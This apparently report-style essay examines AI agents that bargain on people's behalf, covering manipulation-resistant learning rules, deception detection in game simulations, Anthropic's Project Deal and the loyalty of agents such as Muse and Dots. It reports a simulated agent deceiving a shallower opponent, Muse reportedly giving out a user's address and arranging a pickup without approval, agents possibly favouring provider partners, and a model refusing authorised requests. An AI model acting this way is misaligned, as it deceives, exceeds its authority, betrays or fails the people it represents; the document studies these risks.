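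Resisting manipulation can conflict with keeping payoffs secret. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, there are games in which a leader can discover its best commitment fairly quickly against any no-swap-regret learner but needs exponential time against a mean-based one, probably because a mean-based learner's accumulated record hides its reaction to anything new. That record also lets the leader exploit the learner.

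A provider that sells one representative to thousands of freelancers could hardly keep the representative's learning rule secret, because the platform could buy a copy and study it. Each freelancer's limit is easier to protect.

### Choosing a rule for an unknown opponent

The representative may not know the platform's payoffs either. A learning rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule would earn the learner at least as much against every possible opponent and more against some. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) proves that no-swap-regret rules are Pareto-optimal, but that infinitely many others are too. Exponential Weights is not Pareto-optimal in some games, where another rule would serve the learner better whatever the opponent's payoffs.

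The paper describes each rule by its menu, the set of long-run patterns of play that an opponent can bring about. All no-swap-regret rules have the same menu, and the menu of every no-regret rule contains this shared menu. A designer can start from the shared menu and add outcomes that both sides might like. The learner offers these outcomes and switches to a no-swap-regret rule if the opponent departs from them.

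*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) treats the choice of rule as a Stackelberg game. The learner, which knows only how likely each kind of opponent is, commits to a rule first. The opponent then sees the rule and chooses its best response. The paper shows how to compute the best no-regret rule efficiently. Without the no-regret requirement, the problem is much harder in large games with many possible opponents.

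Dropping that requirement could change whether the platform accepts the freelancer's offer. Suppose her representative offers to take turns and falls back on a no-swap-regret rule if the platform refuses. The platform would get 5 a week from taking turns but almost 6 from refusing and always demanding 6, so it refuses. If the representative instead falls back on demanding 6, as in the conditional commitment described earlier, the platform might accept an offer worth just 4.1 a week to it.

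How much to offer depends on the platform's alternatives. Suppose it might have another worker available who is worth 4.5 a week to it. The platform would accept an offer of 4.6 whether or not it has the other worker, which would leave her with 5.4. An offer of 4.1 would leave her with 5.9 if there is no other worker and nothing if there is, so it is better only if the chance of another worker is below about 8%.

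This kind of leadership requires the platform to know what the representative will do after a refusal, while protection against steering requires secrecy. She can partly have both by publishing the offer and the penalty but keeping her own limit secret. However, the method for computing the best rule assumes that the opponent knows the learner's payoffs, so it doesn't cover cases where her limit is secret.

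### Why a shallow player misreads a deeper one

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence for players that can't model their opponents in depth. A player's depth of mentalising is the number of layers in its model of other players' thinking, counted from −1 for a player that only reacts. A player of depth 0 models others as depth −1, a player of depth 1 models them as depth 0, and so on. Depth doesn't correspond exactly to order of awareness, because a player of depth 0 already plans around how a simple opponent will react.

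A player of depth k keeps a list of possible opponents, all of depth k − 1, and updates their probabilities as it observes what its opponent does. A deeper opponent isn't on the list, so no evidence can make the player believe it is facing one. The player can't add one to the list either. A deeper opponent has a complete model of the player, so to model that opponent, the player would need a complete model of itself, including the list.

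Alon and colleagues simulated the consequences in an ultimatum game with 12 trials. In each trial a sender has one unit of money and offers part of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. The receiver has depth 0 and believes the sender is one of three types:

- a sender that makes random offers,
- one that wants to keep at least 0.1 of the unit, or
- one that wants to keep at least 0.5.

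The last two types open with offers near zero and raise them after a rejection, so the receiver's best plan against them is to reject low offers. Rejecting a random sender's offers achieves nothing, so the receiver accepts every offer from that type.

A sender of depth 1 can predict all of this and pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the two calculating types would almost never make. Once the receiver concludes that the sender is random, the sender cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. The sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

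The receiver never detected anything wrong because it only compared the types on its list with each other. A random sender is equally likely to produce any particular sequence of offers, so no sequence counts against the sender being random. But a random sender would make five consecutive offers of 0.1 or less only about once in 5,000 attempts. The receiver would have detected a problem if it had also tested whether the type it considered most likely fitted the evidence.

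### Detecting exploitation and making it costly

Alon and colleagues add such a check to a standard framework for nested beliefs, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP). They call the result the aleph-IPOMDP. In each trial it works like this:

1. For every type of opponent on its list, the player simulates many possible games and records the opponent's moves and its own earnings.
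2. It tests whether the opponent's real moves look typical of each type. If moves don't depend on history, it compares how often each one occurs. Otherwise it compresses the real sequence with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, and checks whether it shrinks about as much as the simulated ones. A sequence with too much repetition shrinks too far.
3. It tests whether its total earnings fall within the range that each type would produce.
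4. It permanently rules out any type that fails either test.
5. If at least one type remains, it plays as usual. If none remains, it switches to a defensive policy.

The defensive policy depends on the game. In the ultimatum game, the receiver rejects every later offer. The sender knows how the mechanism works and can predict when it will react.

This forced the sender to vary its offers and to keep the receiver's earnings up. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. However, the receiver wasn't necessarily better off. Against the sender with the threshold of 0.1, some settings left the receiver's income roughly unchanged, and others cut it by more than half. The sender with the threshold of 0.5 took part only under lenient settings, because stricter ones required offers it didn't consider worthwhile.

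The mechanism did better in a zero-sum game, also with 12 trials. The row player knows which of two payoff tables applies, and the column player has to guess it from the row player's choices. With one column, the column player loses nothing under the first table and 4 points under the second. Another column does the reverse. A row player of depth 1 misleads a column player of depth 0 by opening with the row that suits the wrong table, which produced an average gap of 7 points between them. A column player of depth 2 recognizes the bluff and uses a third column to win 2 points a trial from the row player.

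Alon and colleagues then gave the bluffer the aleph mechanism. It detected that the column player's choices were not those of a depth-0 player, and switched to the row with the best worst case, which was also the honest choice. The deeper player replied with the column where it lost nothing, and both got 0. A defensive policy sacrifices little in a zero-sum game, because there are no shared gains to give up. In the ultimatum game, which is closer to bargaining, a receiver who uses one loses every remaining offer.

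### False alarms and cheating below the threshold

Suppose the platform's budget is tight in half of all weeks, at random, and only the platform knows which ones. The freelancer and the platform agree that she will accept 4 in those weeks and get 6 in the others, so she expects 260 units a year. Her representative can apply such a test by counting how often the platform says that money is tight, and no longer accepting 4 once the count is implausibly high.

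| The alarm goes off at | Chance of a false alarm in a year with an honest platform | What a careful cheat can take in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 29 tight weeks out of 52 | 24% | about 4 units |
| 32 tight weeks out of 52 | 6% | about 10 units |

A platform that knows the alarm goes off at 32 can claim 31 tight weeks every year, five more than the true average, and gain 2 units from each false claim. The representative can't stop this without punishing honest platforms more often. But the test limits the loss, because without it the platform could claim that every week was tight and take 52 units.

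Alon and colleagues found the same trade-off. Under strict settings, the receiver mistook senders that really were random for deceivers and lost most of the income it could have had from them. The settings that worked best against one kind of sender were not the best against the others. False alarms also have other causes:

- The player's assumptions about honest behaviour may be wrong.
- An opponent simpler than those on the list fits none of the descriptions and can set off the alarm, although the player could model it perfectly well.
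- The earnings test reacts to unexpectedly high income as well as low, so a generous opponent can trigger it, unless the designer makes the test one-sided.

The freelancer's representative also has to learn what honest behaviour looks like. If it learns this from the platform's own record, and the platform has been unfair from the beginning, the representative will treat unfairness as normal. Learning from other platforms' records would be safer.

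Deterrence works only if the threat is credible. Because rejecting every offer hurts the representative's own principal, the representative must be unable to back down, and the platform must know this. In the simulations, the response was automatic and the sender knew about it. The threat also weakens as a contract nears its end, because the representative has less left to withhold. Alon and colleagues suggest that the mechanism should allow for last-minute betrayal.

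Ending all cooperation is also a drastic response to what may be a misunderstanding. Alon and colleagues propose grading how well the opponent's behaviour fits instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, and suggest that a warning could be enough where the players can communicate. A player could also respond to an alarm by modelling its opponent more deeply, but Alon and colleagues note that this could turn into a resource-intensive arms race.

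### The two designs beside a learning-aware representative

| | No-swap-regret rule | Detection and deterrence | Learning-aware representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guarantee** | The opponent's long-run average stays at or below its Stackelberg value | None in general, though the test limits undetected cheating | None |
| **What it must know** | What each of its own moves would have earned | How honest opponents behave | How the opponent learns, or similar opponents to practise on |
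| **What it gives up** | The chance to lead | Income after an alarm, including a false one | Any proven limit on its losses |
| **Freelancer's weekly income if the platform never moves from 6** | Close to 4 in the long run | 0 after the alarm | 4 from the week it concedes |
| **Freelancer's weekly income if the platform adapts to the representative** | Close to 4 | About 5, if the agreed pattern is taking turns | Up to 6, less any weeks lost to clashes |

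The no-swap-regret rule needs the least information and is the only one of the three supported by a proof. It suits dealings with many quick rounds in which an opponent can profit from changing its behaviour over time, as in the game with Top and Bottom. It gives little help to someone whose opponent can make a high demand and stick to it.

Detection and deterrence can protect a fair arrangement that already exists, but the representative needs another way to get the platform to agree to one. The representative also earns the least against a platform that won't move. If the freelancer can't afford weeks without pay, she could limit the punishment to a few weeks, as she could limit how long a learning-aware representative holds out. The platform would then weigh its losses in those weeks against what it could gain afterwards. Suppose she would refuse for five weeks and then accept 4 for the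 remaining 45 weeks of a 50-week contract. Compared with taking turns, the platform would lose 25 units during the refusal and gain 45 afterwards. To deter it, she would have to be ready to refuse for at least nine weeks, in which case the platform would lose 45 units and gain only 41.

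## What the person gains and loses by handing over the bargaining

A representative that resists every attempt at shaping can still leave the freelancer poorer if it bargains badly, reveals too much or also serves somebody else. The third premise in the case for delegation is that the representative pursues her interests. The benefit to her also depends on how using an agent changes the rest of her bargaining position.

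### The parts of a bargaining position

How well a side does depends on what it gets if the talks fail, how long it can wait, what it knows, how firmly it can commit itself to a position, and how skilfully it bargains.

A freelancer's agent can look for other clients while she works, which can improve what she gets if talks with the platform fail. If it finds one who pays 5, no demand from the platform can leave her with less than 5. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), expects agents to help people this way by monitoring offers continuously. But using an agent can close off deals. Amazon blocked Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. In Reuters's test for *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), Muse also couldn't search Target's website or get past Walmart's login. A freelancer whose agent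 is shut out has to bargain herself or lose the client.

If the freelancer refuses 4 units a week for ten weeks, she gives up 40 units, whether she or the software does the refusing. Software doesn't get tired of waiting, so delegating helps her hold out longer only if she would otherwise have given in out of frustration rather than need.

An agent can compare far more offers than the person it represents could, but it also carries her private figures into the talks. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes agents that check prices against what they have learned about how much a user is willing to pay. For someone who sells her work, the equivalent figure is the least she will accept, which she has reason to keep secret.

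Fixed instructions can make her firmer, as Schelling argued, but she loses that advantage if the agent must ask her before closing any deal.

Skill is easier to measure than the other parts, because researchers can give the same goods to different agents and compare the prices.

### Project Deal

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let its model Claude trade their belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price and in what style. Claude agents representing the employees then haggled on Slack for a week in December 2025. Each agent had $100 to spend, and none checked back with the person it represented before closing a deal.

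Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know that the models differed. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people met afterwards to hand over the goods.

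| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Deals completed per person | about 2 more |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 7 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |

The median price was $12, so a weaker agent cost the person it represented about a fifth of a typical item's price. One seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. The agents chose their own trading partners, though, and Anthropic warns that the price effects may be overstated if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

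People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. Chance could easily produce that split, and 28 people are too few to reveal a modest preference. Those who preferred their Haiku result may also have had good reasons, since the items a person ends up with can matter more than a few dollars. Still, a provider that waited for complaints would not have learned that Haiku was costing its users money.

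Telling the agent to be aggressive had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more, and the difference was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for the asking price. So the asking price a person gives her agent may matter more than the tone she requests, unless those sellers had better goods. Anthropic notes that its finding is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that how people prompt their agents does affect the results.

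The experiment took place among colleagues in a market that Anthropic had deliberately kept friendly. Agents had no reason to sacrifice one deal for better terms in the next, and nobody had trained an agent to shape or deceive the others. The experiment measured skill at one-off haggling, but the freelancer's losses come from repeated bargaining.

### Costly mistakes

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with each other over cars, electronics and property. The buyer's agent had a budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Each negotiation was independent of the others and could last up to 30 rounds.

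A weak agent cost sellers more than it cost buyers. Against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models tested, three weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bargained with a copy of itself. Three weaker sellers took in 7% to 14% less. The freelancer is a seller, so she may lose more from a weak agent than someone who only uses one for shopping.

Some models made crude mistakes. The worst, Qwen2.5-7B, went over its buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and below its seller's cost in 7.9%. Several buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite instructions to do so only if necessary. Sellers then raised their offers towards that figure, and some buyers agreed to pay more than the list price. Other buyers kept haggling after the seller had named a firm minimum, until the 30 rounds ran out.

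A subtler failure depended on the information the agent had about its principal. Buyer agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price within budget, and their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller than that of the agents that bargained hardest. A freelancer who tells her representative that she can live on 4 a week might find that it stops bargaining once the platform offers 4.

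The stronger models rarely broke their limits, so newer ones will probably make fewer crude mistakes. Unequal results are harder to eliminate because they depend on the difference between the two agents. Project Deal found them again with newer models.

### Losses she cannot see

When the freelancer made her own demands, she learned something from every round, even if the platform was manipulating what she learned. After a year of delegation, she may have little idea what the platform would accept. *Agentic AI and consumers* warns that people who delegate for a long time may become less able to spot errors and may find it hard to move an agent's "memory" to another provider. The CMA presents these as risks and hasn't measured them. If they occur, a provider could raise its price or let its agent get worse without losing many customers.

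An audit would be only a partial remedy. Muse keeps a record of everything it has done, and OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, have an activity view. From such a record, the freelancer could learn that her agent accepted 4 in week 12, but not whether the platform would have agreed to take turns. Genasci Smith and her co-authors make a similar point about shopping, where the user may never see the options the agent passed over.

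Replaying the negotiation with a different agent can fill this gap. Anthropic could measure Haiku's disadvantage only because it had run the same market several times with different models. But replaying the freelancer's contract against the platform's recorded moves can mislead, because those moves don't change in response to the new agent. Suppose both sides demanded 6 for three weeks, and then the platform dropped to 4. An agent that always demands 4 would score 12 units more than the freelancer's agent in those three weeks, and the recorded platform would still drop to 4 afterward, as if the new agent had earned that concession. A fair replay needs a live opponent or a good simulation of one.

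She could also compare two agents by using them in alternate weeks, but her own results would be too noisy. If her weekly income has a standard deviation of 2 units, the difference between two 26-week averages has a standard error of 0.55. A real gap of half a unit a week, worth 26 units over a year, would be hard to distinguish from chance. Pooling the results of a hundred freelancers would reduce the standard error to about 0.06, if the weeks are independent. An auditor with access to many people's records could therefore find losses that none of them could find alone. It would be better to give each freelancer one agent at random for the whole year, so that one agent's bargaining doesn't affect the other's results.

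### Steering the person through her agent's results

A representative may be hard for the platform to shape, but the person it represents still decides what to tell it, and she learns from the results it gets. The platform can therefore shape her instructions through those results.

Suppose she has told her representative to demand 6, and the platform has been demanding 4. She reviews the instruction at fixed intervals, and if a whole period has brought in nothing, she tells the representative to accept 4 from then on. The platform can demand 6 until her first review. These are its results on a 52-week contract, compared with continuing to demand 4:

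| Her first review comes after | Platform forgoes | Platform gains afterwards | Net result for the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 16 | 96 | +80 |
| 13 weeks | 52 | 78 | +26 |
| 26 weeks | 104 | 52 | −52 |

With monthly reviews, she loses 120 units over the year. The representative has followed its instructions throughout, so an auditor would find nothing wrong with its conduct.

A learning-aware representative could recognise the campaign and advise her to hold out. But an incompetent or disloyal agent would also tell her "we are losing now so that we can win later", and after a month without pay she has little reason to believe it. Other freelancers' results would help her decide. If people with the same agent are doing well on other platforms, the problem is probably this platform, not the agent. Those results also cover many platforms, so any one platform controls only a small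 part of them.

The same weakness can reach the agent's training. If a provider trains its agents on users' satisfaction ratings, an opponent can gradually teach them to concede by making concessions pleasant for the user and firmness unpleasant. Project Deal gives some reason to worry, because its participants rated the better and worse agents almost the same.

### Limits on authority in Dots and Muse

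She can protect herself from sudden large losses by limiting what the representative may do. In November 2026 an AI agent in a test run by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority bought nine pizzas under a mandate agreed with Lloyds Bank. The mandate set a maximum for each transaction and for each month. Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026) contrasts this with Muse, which pays by bank card and has no such built-in ceiling. The freelancer might similarly set a rule that the representative can't accept an average below 5 over any ten weeks without asking her. This rule would catch a gradual decline as well as a single bad deal, but the platform could also use it to make the representative refer a decision to her.

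Commercial agents mostly rely on approval instead. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), users must approve every purchase. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* describes a similar process for Dots, in which the user checks the items and the total before approving the payment. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and let people approve some purchases in advance. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reports that by December OpenAI had also made Dots less likely to ask again for permission they already had.

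A user who has to approve a purchase is more likely to catch an absurd order than a mediocre bargain, because they see one price and can't tell whether a better agent would have got a lower one. Approving a wrong order may also make it harder for them to argue afterwards that the mistake wasn't theirs, as Media Drum World points out.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promotes Muse as a negotiator as well as a shopper, and mentions selling a car for more and lowering a bill. For tasks other than purchases, a user can let Muse act without asking each time. A freelancer's weekly demand isn't a purchase, so she could probably give Muse standing permission to bargain.

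An agent may treat permission to negotiate as permission to conclude a deal. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* reports one user's account of how Muse negotiated the sale of a keyboard, gave the buyer his address and arranged an evening pickup, all without his approval. The buyer came to the building and left when nobody answered. The user's screenshots don't establish why Muse treated the pickup as part of its task.

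A product update can also change these limits. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) notes that British regulators expect companies to recheck their legal position when an agent's capabilities change.

### Whose interests the agent serves

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an example of divided loyalty. A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at one seller for $425 and at another for $450, and buys it for $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user is within budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

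The conflict could be worse if one company supplied both the freelancer's representative and the platform's AI. The company would hold both sides' private limits, and the platform would probably be the more valuable customer. Agents from the same supplier can still compete. Every agent in Project Deal came from Anthropic, and Opus still got better prices than Haiku. But Anthropic had no commercial reason to favour the buyers or the sellers.

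OpenAI and Meta do have interests besides the user's. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* reports that OpenAI doesn't use information from Dots to target ads, but wouldn't disclose how much weight Dots give to price, reviews and other signals when they shop. Meta doesn't share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, though it told reporters that shopping through Muse could "indirectly" affect the ads a person sees, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. Meta also has partnerships with many of the retailers Muse chooses from. None of this shows that either agent favours the wrong seller, but a user would struggle to find out if one did.

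The providers' terms offer users limited help. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in April and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty, and that paying for a better subscription generally didn't change this. The survey came before Dots and Muse and didn't cover Meta. In Britain, the CMA got Meta to change its terms for Muse, which now require Meta to use "reasonable skill and care". In the United States, the terms generally cap Meta's liability at $250, according to a Politico comparison reported by the news site El Balad. Both provisions deal mainly with mistakes. An agent can be careful and competent and still prefer its provider's partners, and skill and care alone wouldn't oblige Meta to put the user's interests before its own.

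Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and operate AI agents, especially in high-stakes areas such as finance and healthcare. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent, and they could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm those users. They would need the user's consent before using data for anything but the task, and before certain high-stakes actions. The duty would fall on companies because an AI agent is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages. Existing agency law is unlikely to create this duty by itself, so creating it would take new legislation or regulation.

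The AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft that US Senator Mark Warner released in June 2026, would forbid agents to benefit their providers at the user's expense. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, points out that this will work only if agents can understand what a person wants and the person can understand what the agent does, but neither condition holds yet.

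A duty of loyalty is hard to enforce. A freelancer whose representative gives up half a unit a week in favour of its provider's larger customer loses 26 units a year, too little for a lawsuit even if she notices. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough for this reason, and they also propose that companies report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission. Such reporting would more easily catch an agent that acted without permission than one that conceded slightly too much every week. Enforcing the duty therefore requires the pooled audits described above.

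Providers could also accept specific duties by contract without waiting for a new law. Greenwood wrote such a contract and tested gpt-4o-mini with instructions to follow it. An AI judge passed the model's conduct in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios. In some of the failures, the model refused requests it had authority to carry out, which could lose the deal in a negotiation.

### A stronger agent on the other side

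Even a loyal representative can be outmatched. Zhu, Sun and colleagues tested bargaining with six sizes of the same Qwen model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones got better deals as both buyers and sellers. They worry about consumers with small models on their phones bargaining against merchants with large ones in the cloud.

Project Deal's estimates suggest that matching the other side's stronger agent cancels most of its advantage. When both sides have Haiku, replacing the seller's agent with Opus raises the price by $2.68, and then replacing the buyer's agent lowers it by $2.45. If the two effects add up, the seller gets only 23 cents more than when both had Haiku. As with Hutter's shapers in Chicken, both sides would pay for an upgrade that leaves the division of gains almost unchanged. There is also little sign that stronger agents found more trades overall. The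 real all-Opus market produced 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199.

A publicly provided agent could spare people that expense and protect those who can't afford to upgrade. The American non-profit Consumer Reports runs the nearest existing example, Permission Slip, a service that acts as people's authorised agent. It is also working with Stanford University to develop prototype AI agents and tests of their loyalty. *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems*, from Consumer Reports, suggests that assured loyalty could set non-profit agents apart from commercial ones. But a non-profit has to accept a duty of loyalty explicitly, and Greenwood notes that Consumer Reports' general user agreement denies any fiduciary relationship with its users.

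A public provider could pool thousands of records to detect steering and check its own agent against others. It might struggle to match the platform's spending, and it would have to replace its model regularly to keep up. It would also need the platform to admit its agent. According to Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*, the AI AGENT Act would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers to admit agents that their users have authorised. A smaller platform could still turn the agent away and insist on dealing with the freelancer directly.
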